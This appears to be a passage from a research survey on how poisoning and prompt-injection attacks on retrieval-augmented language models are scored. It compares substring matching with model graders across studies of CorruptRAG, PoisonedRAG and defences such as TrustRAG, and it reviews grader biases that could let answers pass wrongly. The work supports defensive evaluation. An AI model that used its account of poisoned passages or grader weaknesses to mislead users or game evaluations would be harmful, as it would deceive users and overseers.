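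The 17 errors came from only three different answers, because the system often repeated an answer word for word. If the pattern omits a common phrasing, it misjudges every answer that uses that phrasing. A defence that changes how a system words its refusals could then seem to change how often the system fails.

Misleading context gives a system new ways to abstain, which string matching can miss. For example, "The two passages contradict each other on this point" is an abstention but contains no standard refusal phrase. Misleading context can also cause string matching to count a correct answer as an abstention, as with "I don't know why one passage blames vitamin D, but the cause is a lack of vitamin C", which contains "I don't know". Bhowmik's audit found no errors of this second kind, but the system had no planted passages to comment on.

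### The size of the error

A short formula combines the two ways in which a search for the target goes wrong. Let e be the endorsement rate, the share of answers that put the target forward as true. Let f be the share of those endorsements that the search misses, usually because of paraphrase. Let m be the share of all other answers that mention the target anyway. The search finds e(1 − f) of the answers rightly and (1 − e)m wrongly, so

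measured rate = e(1 − f) + (1 − e)m.

Subtracting e gives the error, (1 − e)m − ef. The first term grows as fewer answers endorse the target, because more answers can then mention it without endorsing it.

This helps explain why substring match looked sound in early work. Zou and colleagues compared it with human judgement on attacks that nearly always succeeded, which left few answers for it to miscount. In one test with GPT-4, 99 of 100 answers contained the target, and people judged 93 to be successes. The two counts differed by only six points, but at least six of the seven answers that people judged unsuccessful contained the target, so m was at least 0.86. If a defence had sharply cut the true success rate while m stayed that high, substring match would have missed most of the improvement.

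Suppose a defence teaches a system to comment on suspicious passages. The defence cuts the endorsement rate from 0.50 to 0.10, but raises m from 0.05 to 0.45 because the system now names the false claim to reject it. The share of missed endorsements stays at 0.05. The table shows the result for 1,000 answers.

| | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that endorse the target | 500 | 100 |
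| Of these, found by the search | 475 | 95 |
| Other answers | 500 | 900 |
| Of these, found by the search | 25 | 405 |
| Total found | 500 | 500 |
| Measured attack success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The defence prevents four out of five successful attacks, but the measured rate doesn't change. If m rose any higher, the defence would seem to make things worse. Checking the scoring rule before switching on the defence wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the two errors cancel out at that stage and the measured rate is exactly right.

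A crude rule's errors roughly cancel between two conditions if f and m are the same in both. The measured change then equals the true change multiplied by (1 − f − m), so with both at 0.05, the fall of 40 points would be measured as 36. But a defence that makes the system discuss its sources is likely to change m, which would make the comparison unreliable. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs a check that f and m stayed about the same.

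Dahal and Xiong's results for the TrustRAG defence resemble this example. The substring count stayed at 60 of 100, while the number of answers that a model grader marked as endorsing the target fell from 35 to 11. If every endorsing answer contained the target string, m, the share of non-endorsing answers that contain it, rose from 0.38 to 0.55. These values of m are approximate because they count as non-endorsing about ten answers in each condition on which the grader was uncertain. In a separate check, when the grader gave a definite verdict on endorsement, it agreed with people on 64 of 69 answers. Elsewhere in the study, the two scoring rules rank the defences differently.

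The formula also applies to accuracy if the search looks for the reference answer. In that case, e is the true accuracy, f is the share of correct answers that the search misses, and m is the share of incorrect answers that mention the reference. Suppose a system is right on 80% of questions with clean context and 40% under attack, and the search misses 5% of correct answers in both conditions. With clean context, 2% of incorrect answers mention the reference. Under attack, 30% do, because a deceived system often mentions the correct answer to dismiss it. Measured accuracy is then about 76% with clean context and 56% under attack, a drop of about 20 points when the true drop is 40.

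## When do string matching and model grading agree under attack, and when do they not?

Several studies have used both a string search and a model grader to score the same answers produced under attack, and some have added human labels. The two methods can agree in one sense but not another, because agreement can mean about the same success rate, the same ranking of systems, or the same mark on each answer.

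A scoring method can report nearly the right attack success rate even if most of the successes it counts are false. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) gives an example from a neighbouring field, which tests whether attacks make models comply with harmful requests. The study applied eight scoring methods to the same 1,040 responses. People had labelled 48 of them (4.6%) as successful attacks. OpenAI's moderation tool counted 58 (5.6%), but only 13 of these were among the 48, and its kappa with the human labels was 0.21. Llama Guard 3, a model that flags unsafe content, counted 65, which was further from the human total but included 45 of the 48.

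All eight methods gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 responses, and for 918 of those the verdict was that the attack had failed. Of the 48 successes, 39 were among the 112 responses on which the methods disagreed. When successful attacks are rare, methods can agree on most responses and still disagree about the successes.

### Where the rules mostly agree

Zhang and colleagues tried a model grader in addition to substring match and a hand check. Their full comparison covers six attacks on 100 factual questions. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions, using a prompt that asked for short answers, and also graded the answers. The table shows the attack success rate under each scoring rule. Zhang and colleagues developed one of the attacks, CorruptRAG, which has two versions.

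| Attack | Substring match | Model grader | Hand check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG-AK | 93% | 96% | 96% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89% | 92% | 92% |
| Injected instruction | 88% | 87% | 87% |
| PoisonedRAG, no access to the retriever | 58% | 69% | 73% |
| PoisonedRAG, access to the retriever | 49% | 59% | 58% |
| Corpus poisoning | 9% | 10% | 10% |

Substring match, the model grader and the hand check all rank the attacks in the same order. The grader is within 1 point of the hand check for every attack but one, where it is off by 4. Substring match is within 3 points of the hand check for four attacks, but 15 and 9 points too low for the two versions of PoisonedRAG.

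The wording of the false text probably explains the difference. The CorruptRAG texts and the injected instruction spell out the target answer, so a system that accepts them is likely to repeat it. A language model writes the PoisonedRAG passages, which may express the same claim in other words. Zhang and colleagues report only rates, so we can't tell how often the methods agreed on individual answers.

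The second, larger comparison comes from *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, which tests a defence that stops the model from linking the retrieved passages to one another as it processes them. The study used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and scored the answers with both substring match and Microsoft's Phi-3-medium as grader. The table shows attack success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model given five passages, one of them false.

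| Dataset | Substring match, without → with defence | Model grader, without → with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 41% → 17% | 53% → 28% |
| HotpotQA | 68% → 41% | 73% → 46% |
| TriviaQA | 47% → 20% | 44% → 24% |

On Natural Questions, the grader's scores are 11 to 12 points higher than those from substring match, but the two rules measure almost the same improvement, 24 and 25 points. On HotpotQA, both measure an improvement of 27 points. They differ more on TriviaQA, where the improvement is 27 points by substring match and 20 by the grader. The grader does not always give higher scores than substring match.

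The study concludes that the relative performance of the defences stays the same under both rules. That holds for large differences but not for all the small ones. Discern&Answer, a defence that has the model pick out reliable passages, scored 41% on Natural Questions against 38% for the undefended system under substring match, but 53% against 54% under the grader. The order also reversed when the system read ten passages. Differences this small could be due to chance, so the reversals don't show which rule is right.

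This agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the study's grader was instructed to count an attack as successful if the response included the target answer, which is close to what substring match does. A grader that checked whether the response endorsed the target answer might have agreed with substring match less often. Without human labels, we don't know which method gave more accurate attack success rates.

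### Where the rules disagree

Dahal and Xiong did ask their grader about endorsement, and got very different results. They tested four versions of a system built on Llama 3 8B. The first had no defence, and the second used KeywordAgg, which has the model answer from separate passages and then combines the answers. The third had a prompt telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence, and the fourth used TrustRAG. In each cell of the table, the first number is how many of 100 answers contained the target string, and the second is how many the grader marked as endorsing the target.

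| System | HotpotQA, one false passage | HotpotQA, five | Natural Questions, one | Natural Questions, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60 / 35 | 96 / 77 | 64 / 42 | 92 / 59 |
| KeywordAgg | 60 / 34 | 91 / 58 | 42 / 20 | 82 / 47 |
| Cautious prompt | 72 / 61 | 94 / 76 | 70 / 55 | 92 / 65 |
| TrustRAG | 60 / 11 | 32 / 9 | 46 / 7 | 14 / 2 |

String matching gives a higher count than the grader in all 16 cells, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that substring match mostly undercounted successes. Even without a defence, the two counts already differ by 19 to 33 answers in 100.

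The two rules agree more on how the systems rank than on the counts themselves. The table gives 24 pairwise comparisons of systems, six in each column. The rules agree on the better system in 19, the string counts are tied in four, and the rules disagree in one. The disagreement is on Natural Questions with one false passage, where KeywordAgg has fewer target strings than TrustRAG (42 versus 46) but more endorsements (20 versus 7).

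The grader marked 11 TrustRAG answers and 13 KeywordAgg answers "uncertain" in that test. Even if all 11 uncertain TrustRAG answers were endorsements, TrustRAG would have 18, still fewer than KeywordAgg's 20 clear endorsements. On the 77 questions for which the grader gave a definite verdict on both systems, TrustRAG's endorsement rate was 14 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval of 4 to 24 points. The string counts differ by only 4 in 100, which chance could easily produce. So the string search missed a real difference, but it didn't provide good evidence for the wrong defence.

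The ties are more misleading than the reversal. A tester who looked only at the string counts would probably conclude that TrustRAG was useless on HotpotQA with one false passage. String matching can also understate harm. The cautious prompt raised endorsements from 35 to 61, but the string count only from 60 to 72.

Dahal and Xiong's manual review of the 40 changed string labels supports the grader's finding of an improvement, but a smaller one. They confirmed 16 prevented failures and 6 new ones, a net improvement of 10 answers, while the grader's counts imply 24.

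One likely reason for the difference is that the review left out 40 questions on which the target appeared both with and without the defence. On some of these, the system may have gone from endorsing the target to naming it only to reject it. A string search can't detect that change, and the review missed it too because it covered only answers whose string label changed. Grader errors could also explain part of the difference.

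### How good are the grader's labels?

The grader's counts improve on string counts only if its labels are reliable. Dahal and Xiong checked 100 labels by hand, without knowing which system had produced each answer. They deliberately included many difficult cases, such as answers whose label changed when a defence was switched on and answers the grader had called uncertain. The figures therefore probably understate how well the grader does on ordinary answers.

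The people in this audit had to answer yes or no, while the grader could also return "uncertain". On endorsement, the grader agreed with them in 64 of its 69 definite verdicts (kappa 0.74). It marked another 26 answers "uncertain", and counting those as disagreements lowers agreement to 64 of 95. On whether the answer was correct, it agreed in 50 of 68 definite verdicts (kappa 0.40), or 50 of 98 when uncertain verdicts count as disagreements.

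*Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement. Its defence splits the work between several agents so that the one writing the answer never sees the retrieved documents. DeepSeek-Chat marked each answer as endorsing, rejecting or unclear about the false claim. Three people labelled a sample of 100 answers without seeing DeepSeek-Chat's labels. Their majority label matched the model's on 98 answers, with a kappa of 0.96.

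Much of the gap between the two audits comes from their design. The Cordon-MAS annotators could choose "unclear" as well as yes or no, so they could agree with the grader when its verdict was unclear. With only yes or no, the 10 answers that the grader marked unclear would have counted as disagreements, and total agreement would have been about 88%. The Cordon-MAS sample was probably also easier to label. Half of it came from the Cordon-MAS system, which declined to answer 40% of questions even with clean context, and a refusal is easy to recognise as not endorsing anything.

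The two disagreements also show that people and graders need the same definitions. According to the study's text, the grader marked both answers as endorsements, while people called them unclear because the answers hedged with phrases such as "some studies suggest". The human guidelines class such hedges as unclear, but under one of the two grading prompts printed in the study, they count as endorsements.

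The results table in Yu and colleagues doesn't support their conclusion that their grader tends to report too many successful attacks. The table contains one disagreement instead of two, and in that one, people saw an endorsement where the grader marked the answer unclear. Agreement is high with either count, but we can't tell in which direction the grader errs.

Two attack studies also found high agreement. In one of them, *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), a Qwen3 model received the question, the reference answer, the target answer and the response, and decided whether the response accepted the target. A manual review found 98% of 150 verdicts correct. Regrading a 5% sample gave the same verdict 99.1% of the time, so randomness added little error. Reviewing finished verdicts is a weaker check than independent labelling, though, because a reviewer who sees the verdict may go along with it.

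*ToxicRAG* compared its grader with the majority of three people on 300 attacked answers, and they agreed on 285. The success rates were even closer. On web search questions, the grader and the people disagreed on four of 100 answers, but the errors cancelled out and both counted 54 successes. On HotpotQA, the grader wrongly counted 5 of the 25 failed attacks as successes. A false alarm rate of one in five would badly distort the results of a strong defence, where nearly all attacks fail, but 25 answers are too few to estimate the rate well.

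The table puts these checks side by side.

| Study | What the grader judged | Answers | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Endorsement of the false claim | 100 | 98% |
| *Logic Hijacking of RAG* | Acceptance of the target | 150 | 98% |
| *ToxicRAG* | Attack success | 300 | 95% |
| Dahal and Xiong | Endorsement, definite verdicts only | 69 | 93% |
| Dahal and Xiong | Endorsement, all verdicts | 95 | 67% |
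| Dahal and Xiong | Correctness, definite verdicts only | 68 | 74% |
| Dahal and Xiong | Correctness, all verdicts | 98 | 51% |

### Why endorsement is easier to grade than correctness

To judge endorsement, the grader has to decide whether the answer presents one known claim as true. If the target is "vitamin D", it looks for a statement about vitamin D. Most answers that never mention the target, even in other words, are easy to mark "no". The testers also chose the target, so they could make it specific and clearly false.

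Judging whether an answer is correct takes more decisions than judging whether it endorses the planted wrong answer. The answer may be less specific than the reference, cover only part of it, add a second claim that is wrong, or be right in a way the reference doesn't list. If the question asks what causes scurvy and the planted answer is vitamin D, "poor nutrition" clearly doesn't endorse the planted answer, but whether it counts as correct depends on how much detail the tester requires.

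In their test with clean context, Dahal and Xiong graded 200 TrustRAG answers to HotpotQA questions for correctness. The grader marked 29 as correct and 147 as uncertain. If its definite verdicts were right, TrustRAG's clean accuracy was between 14.5% and 88%. For the undefended system, the same calculation gives a range of 43.5% to 83.5%. The study could therefore show that TrustRAG reduced endorsement of false claims, but not whether it made the system less useful.

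Correctness may not always be this hard to grade. The grader was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and TrustRAG writes long, explanatory answers. Chandak and colleagues got good results from recent large models, though on questions chosen because they had one specific answer. A newer grader might do much better on Dahal and Xiong's answers, but none of these studies tested one.

A grader also has to suit the task. *ProGRank* (2026) reports attack success rates from both a model grader and substring matching, which makes the results easier to check. But its grader is Llama Guard 3, the unsafe-content classifier from the harmful-request tests. Good performance on those tests doesn't show that it can distinguish an answer that endorses "vitamin D" from one that endorses "vitamin C".

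### What makes the rules agree?

We expect string matching and model grading to agree when answers are short, the reference and target strings are clearly different, no defence makes the system discuss conflicting passages, and the effect is large. The results support some of these conditions better than others.

Short answers reduce false matches because they leave little room to mention a claim without endorsing it. When Zhang and colleagues asked for short answers, substring match never overstated the hand-checked rate by more than 1 point. But short answers do little about paraphrase, and substring match still missed many successes of the two PoisonedRAG attacks.

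Testers can also shorten the answers afterwards. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, send any answer that is longer than four words or contains a list through an extractor that never sees the reference answer. They then compare the result strictly with the reference and its known aliases. Their own system needs a step like this because it outputs both the answer in the context and the answer from the model's own knowledge before settling on one, so a substring search would often find both. The final comparison stays transparent, but the extractor has to identify which answer the system settled on, and its errors become scoring errors. Testers would need to check for these errors as they would with a model grader.

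Making the target and reference strings distinct prevents some clear scoring mistakes. *PURPOSE* (2026), an attack study, gives an example where the reference answer is "midpiece" and the target contains the same word. The study's old scoring rule counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the target and not the reference. Any answer that contained this target also contained the reference, so the rule could never record a success, and it credited the defence even though the system had endorsed the target.

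However, overlap between the strings explains little of the disagreement that Dahal and Xiong found. Questions that name the target are probably more common in HotpotQA than in Natural Questions, so if they were the main cause, the two rules should agree much better on Natural Questions. But for the undefended system with one false passage, the string count exceeded the grader's count by 22 on Natural Questions and by 25 on HotpotQA.

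The evidence is stronger that the two scoring rules start to disagree when a defence makes the system discuss conflicts. With one false passage, KeywordAgg changed the string count and the endorsement count by nearly the same amount, 0 and 1 on HotpotQA and 22 and 22 on Natural Questions. TrustRAG, which has the model resolve conflicts, changed them by 0 and 24 on HotpotQA and by 18 and 35 on Natural Questions. The sparse-attention defence fits this pattern. It changes how the model reads the passages without asking it to comment on them, and the improvements were similar under both rules. One exception is KeywordAgg with five false passages on HotpotQA, which lowered the string count by 5 but endorsements by 19.

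A stricter string rule doesn't solve this. ProGRank counts an attack as successful only if the answer contains the target and not the reference, and counts an answer as correct only if it contains the reference and not the target, so an answer that mentions both counts as neither. On the five scurvy answers in the earlier table, this rule gives 20% accuracy and a 0% attack success rate, while a careful reader finds 60% and 20%.

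PURPOSE uses a grader with a separate label for answers that give both the reference and the target, such as one system's answer that listed both "1850" and "1851" as correct. PURPOSE counts these answers as successful attacks, while its old string rule counted them as successful defences. The two rules define a successful attack differently, so a more accurate grader wouldn't make them agree.

When a defence has a large effect, string matching is more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size. Dahal and Xiong's data allow 12 comparisons, with each of three defences compared with the undefended system in four tests. The change in the string count differed from the change in endorsements by up to 24 answers in 100, so a larger change in the string count would have had the right direction in all 12 comparisons. With five false passages, for example, TrustRAG lowered the string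 count by 64 on HotpotQA and 78 on Natural Questions, and the improvements measured by the grader were 68 and 57.

But a small difference in string-match scores can hide a large effect, as it did for TrustRAG on HotpotQA with one false passage. A tester who uses a model grader only after string matching finds something interesting would miss this kind of result.

### Small and dated test systems

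These conclusions rest on few questions and old models. Zhang and colleagues' comparison used 100 questions and tested GPT-4o-mini. Dahal and Xiong used 100 questions per dataset, but in groups of ten that shared false passages, so the results are less independent than 100 separate questions would be. The answers they rescored came from Llama 3 8B, another small model from 2024. The sparse-attention study had ten times as many questions, but nearly all its models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. None of the three studies rescored answers from a leading 2026 model, and all of them used factual questions with short reference answers.

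String matching could become less reliable as models improve, even if they resist false passages more often, because answers that name the target without endorsing it distort the count more when endorsements are rarer. If a strong model endorses the target in 5% of answers but names it in 30% of the rest while explaining why it is wrong, a search that catches every endorsement will give an attack success rate of 33.5% instead of 5%. If the same model gives only short answers, it may hardly ever name the target without endorsing it, and the search would be nearly right.

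## What biases do model graders have, and which affect a correctness verdict?

A grader is biased if something irrelevant to the task, such as an answer's length or formatting, systematically changes its verdicts. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish bias from ordinary error, in which the grader misjudges an answer because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly. The usual test for bias is to change only the irrelevant feature and count how many verdicts change.

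A grader may answer the same prompt differently the second time, so some verdicts that change when two answers are swapped would have changed anyway. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract these. If swapping two answers changes 10 of 100 verdicts and resending the same prompt changes 4, they report an excess of 6. They tested two graders from 2024 and five from 2026.

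Most of the evidence on model graders' biases comes from tests in which the grader picks the better of two answers. A correctness grader marks one answer against a reference, so some of these biases can't affect it, and the others may be larger or smaller than in those tests.

### Position

Position bias is a preference for the answer shown first or second. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured it in a study of 21 graders from nine providers, which produced about 541,000 judgements. The study used three sets of answer pairs. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chat answers, labelled with human preferences, JudgeBench has 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

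On MT-Bench, each grader saw every pair of answers in both orders. A grader with no position bias would choose the first answer half the time, so the measure of bias is |P(first answer wins) − 0.5|. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose the answer in its favoured position about 69% of the time.

Qwen 3 8B also had the highest test-retest reliability of the graders tested for it, at 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. Repeating a test reveals random variation, but a grader that always makes the same mistake would still score 1. For the same reason, the regrading check in *Logic Hijacking of RAG* shows that the grader was stable but not that it was right.

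Position bias is much smaller in recent models. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for the five graders from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for the two older graders. It hasn't disappeared on hard pairs, though. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) used LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer is superficially attractive. Reversing the order changed 14.7% of MiniMax-M2.7's verdicts, although this figure includes chance changes.

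This bias can't affect a grader that sees only one answer. The order of the response, the reference and the verdict labels in the prompt might still matter, but none of these studies tested that.

### Length

Soumik (2026) measured length bias with 50 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long but with no new facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

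| Grader | Length bias |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

The direction of the length preference therefore depends on the model family. One passage in the study still says that all the models prefer concise answers, but the corrected results contradict it. On another 25 pairs, where the shorter answer was incomplete because it had been cut off, each of the five graders chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

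Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 graders, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between the verdict and the difference in length stayed below 0.011. But they used ordinary MT-Bench answers, which differ in content and quality as well as length, so their result doesn't rule out a preference for padding. The padded pairs test for that preference more directly, although 50 pairs per grader is a small sample.

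The newest graders seem to be biased against padding. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, all five graders from 2026 chose it less often. Both answers were factually correct and differed only in clarity and coherence, so a grader that switched to the other answer might still have marked both as correct.

Length could affect a verdict on a single answer, because a long answer may look more complete or make an error harder to notice. In 2023, Kamalloo and colleagues saw InstructGPT mark long wrong answers as correct. But none of the newer studies padded single answers and had graders mark them against a reference.

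### Citations, formatting and tone

Graders show authority bias when they respond to signs of expertise, such as citations, that don't bear on whether the answer is right. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave graders pairs of answers with the same content, one of which also displayed source labels or evidence blocks. The correct verdict was a tie. On questions from HotpotQA, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Extra length alone didn't explain the effect.

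Citations can also count against an answer. Lukassen and colleagues attached invented references to the better answer and found that graders from 2026 then favoured it less. Some of the references were implausible, so the graders may have been right to do this. The two results don't show whether graders would mark down an answer for citing a real but irrelevant source.

Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. When graders compared the same content in plain prose and with headings and lists, four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76 on the same kind of scale as for length. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored +0.10. Those four graders chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose it 57% of the time on average.

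Zhou and colleagues tested several features by removing each one from the better answer and adding it to the worse one. They then counted how many originally correct verdicts became wrong. For their four strongest general-purpose graders, all models from 2025, the rates were:

- 11% to 31% for length
- 12% to 22% for attractive formatting
- 6% to 12% for a confident instead of a hedged tone
- 3% to 11% for citations.

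These rates include verdicts that changed by chance, which can be numerous. Across all twelve biases in the study, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts changed from correct to wrong and 291 from wrong to correct.

Zhao and colleagues report that when one answer was right and the other wrong, their three main graders chose the right one at least 93% of the time, whichever answer had the citations. Presentation mattered much more when both answers were equally good. We therefore expect presentation to affect a correctness verdict mainly in borderline cases, such as vague or incomplete answers, though we would need a reference-based test to confirm this.

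### Self-preference

A model may give its own answers high marks because it favours them or because they are good. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that each chose story elements from a fixed list and then graded one another's selections. The models wrote no text, so they couldn't recognise their own writing style.

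Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others' on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other grader also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues controlled for the quality of the selections and each grader's severity, and removed two graders that gave almost everything similar scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points.

Chae and colleagues found that graders scored selections labelled "your own selection" 0.43 points higher on average than the same selections labelled as coming from "another language model", whether or not the label was true. The graders scored one selection at a time, so this bias can occur without a pairwise comparison. It also appeared when the models graded research proposals, where the labels raised the overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered the score for feasibility. The researchers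 did not test questions with a verifiable answer.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026) came closer to a robustness test in *Eval-Pair Matrix*. They altered one fact in the source passages for each of 275 questions and had GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answer from the altered text. The same three models then checked every answer against the original passages, without being told what had changed or which model had written the answer.

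Selvam and Ghosh compared graders on the same answer, so differences in answer quality couldn't affect the result. When an answer repeated the false claim, the model that wrote it flagged an error 0.5 percentage points less often than the other two graders did (95% interval from 2.7 points less to 1.7 points more). They found no robust evidence that graders broadly miss the planted errors in their own model's answers.

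Selvam and Ghosh also found that when an answer avoided the planted claim, the model that wrote it flagged an error 4.3 points less often than the other models did. They don't regard this as leniency, because such answers can contain other errors. In a targeted check of 25 of these flagged answers, a person found 22 other real errors and no clear false alarms. But if most of these flags are right, a grader that raises fewer of them is missing more real errors. The study therefore doesn't rule out a small self-preference on errors that nobody planted.

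### The grading prompt

A grader's verdicts also depend on how testers word the task. In Soumik's study, Claude Sonnet 4 with a minimal prompt agreed with people on 58.0% of 400 MT-Bench comparisons. Asking it to reason step by step raised agreement to 65.2%. A prompt that added a list of criteria, run in both answer orders, raised it to 69.5%. The same changes hardly affected GPT-4o, which stayed between 65% and 66%. On LLMBar, adding the list of criteria alone lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 66.5% to 58.5%.

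Instructions against bias can also make graders miss differences in quality. Zhao and colleagues used increasingly strict prompts telling graders to ignore citations. The strictest prompt stopped graders from choosing worse answers because of their citations, but graders also began to call a tie when one answer was moderately better. In those pairs, both answers were correct, but the worse one left out a step of the supporting evidence. Graders wouldn't need that distinction for a correct-or-incorrect verdict, but they would if the rubric required supporting evidence.

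The prompt matters with a reference answer too, since it still decides what counts as correct. The table summarises the biases.

| Bias | Recent size | Source | Can it affect one answer marked against a reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | At most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance, for 2026 graders | Lukassen and colleagues | No, it needs two answers |
| Length | −0.12 to +0.44 | Soumik | Probably, but the size is unknown |
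| Citations | Chosen in 47% to 86% of equivalent pairs | Zhao and colleagues | Possibly, mainly in borderline cases |
| Formatting | +0.10 to +0.76 | Soumik | Possibly, mainly in borderline cases |
| Confident tone | 6% to 12% of correct verdicts become wrong | Zhou and colleagues | Probably, especially for hedged answers |
| Self-preference without labels | 0.5 points fewer planted errors flagged, within chance | Selvam and Ghosh | Yes in principle, but no clear effect on planted errors |
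| "Own work" label | 0.43 points out of 7 | Chae and colleagues | Possibly, if the grader sees a label |
| Grading prompt | Up to 11.5 points of agreement with people | Soumik | Yes |

### The dispute over kappa

Norman and colleagues argue that raw agreement makes graders look far better than they are. On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, by 33.8 to 41.3 points for all 21 graders. The grader with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with people on 84.9% of comparisons but had a kappa of only 0.51. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. They recommend treating kappa or a similar chance-corrected measure as the main result.

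Chance agreement explains only part of the gap on MT-Bench. From the definition of kappa,

p_o − κ = p_e(1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e).

Norman and colleagues put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, since a verdict can be the first answer, the second answer or a tie. With 85% raw agreement, the formula gives a kappa of about 0.78, a gap of 7.5 points. But they calculated raw agreement without the comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. If so, much of the gap would come from graders disagreeing with people about ties.

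Soumik's results support this explanation. That study counted ties in both agreement and kappa, and its best grader had 71.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.55, a gap of 16 points. A correct-or-incorrect verdict has no ties, so a tester shouldn't expect a gap of 33 to 41 points unless one label is much more common than the other.

Kappa can also be misleading, because when one label dominates it can be low even if annotators nearly always agree. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues did not use it to report agreement between their human annotators. Two people agreed on 92% of 200 pairs, and in 183 cases both called the answers equivalent. Kappa for these labels would be about 0.1 at most, which would make the annotators look barely better than chance. The paper instead reports Gwet's AC1, which was 0.92, and PABAK, a version of kappa that assumes the labels are equally common, which was 0.84.

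Norman and colleagues encountered an extreme case of the same problem. In the standard layout of RewardBench, the preferred answer always comes first, so the human label never varies and kappa is zero for every grader, however accurate. They fixed this by shuffling the order of the answers. Shuffling can't fix the problem in a robustness test, where the labels are skewed because a strong system gives mostly correct answers.

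But the alternatives to kappa, PABAK and AC1, can be too high. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are correct and a grader passes all 100. Its kappa is 0, its PABAK is 0.80 and its AC1 is 0.89, although it has missed every wrong answer. With two labels, PABAK is 2p_o − 1, where p_o is raw agreement, so it adds no information to raw agreement. Kappa is low for this useless grader, but it can also be low for a good one when wrong answers are rare. Sensitivity and specificity, reported with the counts behind them, show which case applies. Testers can also include extra wrong answers in the sample that people check, so that specificity doesn't depend on only a few.

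The test set also matters. Kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench but from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth place on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench. Good agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence that a grader can recognise a correct answer. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so they might do better with full reasoning.

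### Changing the grader

If a system's score changes after testers replace the grader, the change may come from the grader rather than the system. Yang and colleagues call this evaluator-replacement ambiguity. The new grader may be more accurate, have different biases or fail on different questions, and the software that reads its verdicts may handle them differently.

A newer or larger grader isn't always measurably better. Yang and colleagues compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax on four datasets. Only two of 18 upgrades produced a statistically significant gain after correction for multiple tests, and both were the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. On one dataset, where graders mark single answers on a three-level scale, the smallest Qwen3 model matched the human label in 59.5% of cases and the largest in 53.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

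Even a real improvement makes old and new scores hard to compare. Measured accuracy depends on true accuracy a, sensitivity s and specificity t:

measured accuracy = as + (1 − a)(1 − t).

Suppose a system answers 60% of questions correctly under attack. The old grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, so the measured accuracy is 65%. The new grader has the same sensitivity but a specificity of 95%, so the measured accuracy is 59%. The system seems 6 points less robust, although its answers haven't changed. Regrading the saved answers with the new grader would show that the change of grader caused the drop.

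Testers may not know that a grader has changed. Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes update hosted models without notice. They ran all their tests within five weeks.

Using several graders doesn't necessarily remove their biases, because they often make the same errors. In the study by Yang and colleagues, majority voting with Qwen3 1.7B on LLMBar raised accuracy only from 46.3% with one verdict to 48.2% with five. Mixing different models also helped less than it would have if their errors were independent.

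### How biases could distort a robustness comparison

None of these studies measured a grader's biases on the same questions with and without adversarial context, so the effects on the accuracy drop described here are inferences. A bias distorts the comparison most when misleading text, or a defence against it, changes the feature the grader responds to.

Length is one such feature. A system with the TrustRAG defence, for example, writes long answers. If attacked answers are longer than clean ones, a grader biased towards long answers could pass more wrong answers and understate the accuracy drop, while a grader that penalises padding could fail more correct answers and overstate it.

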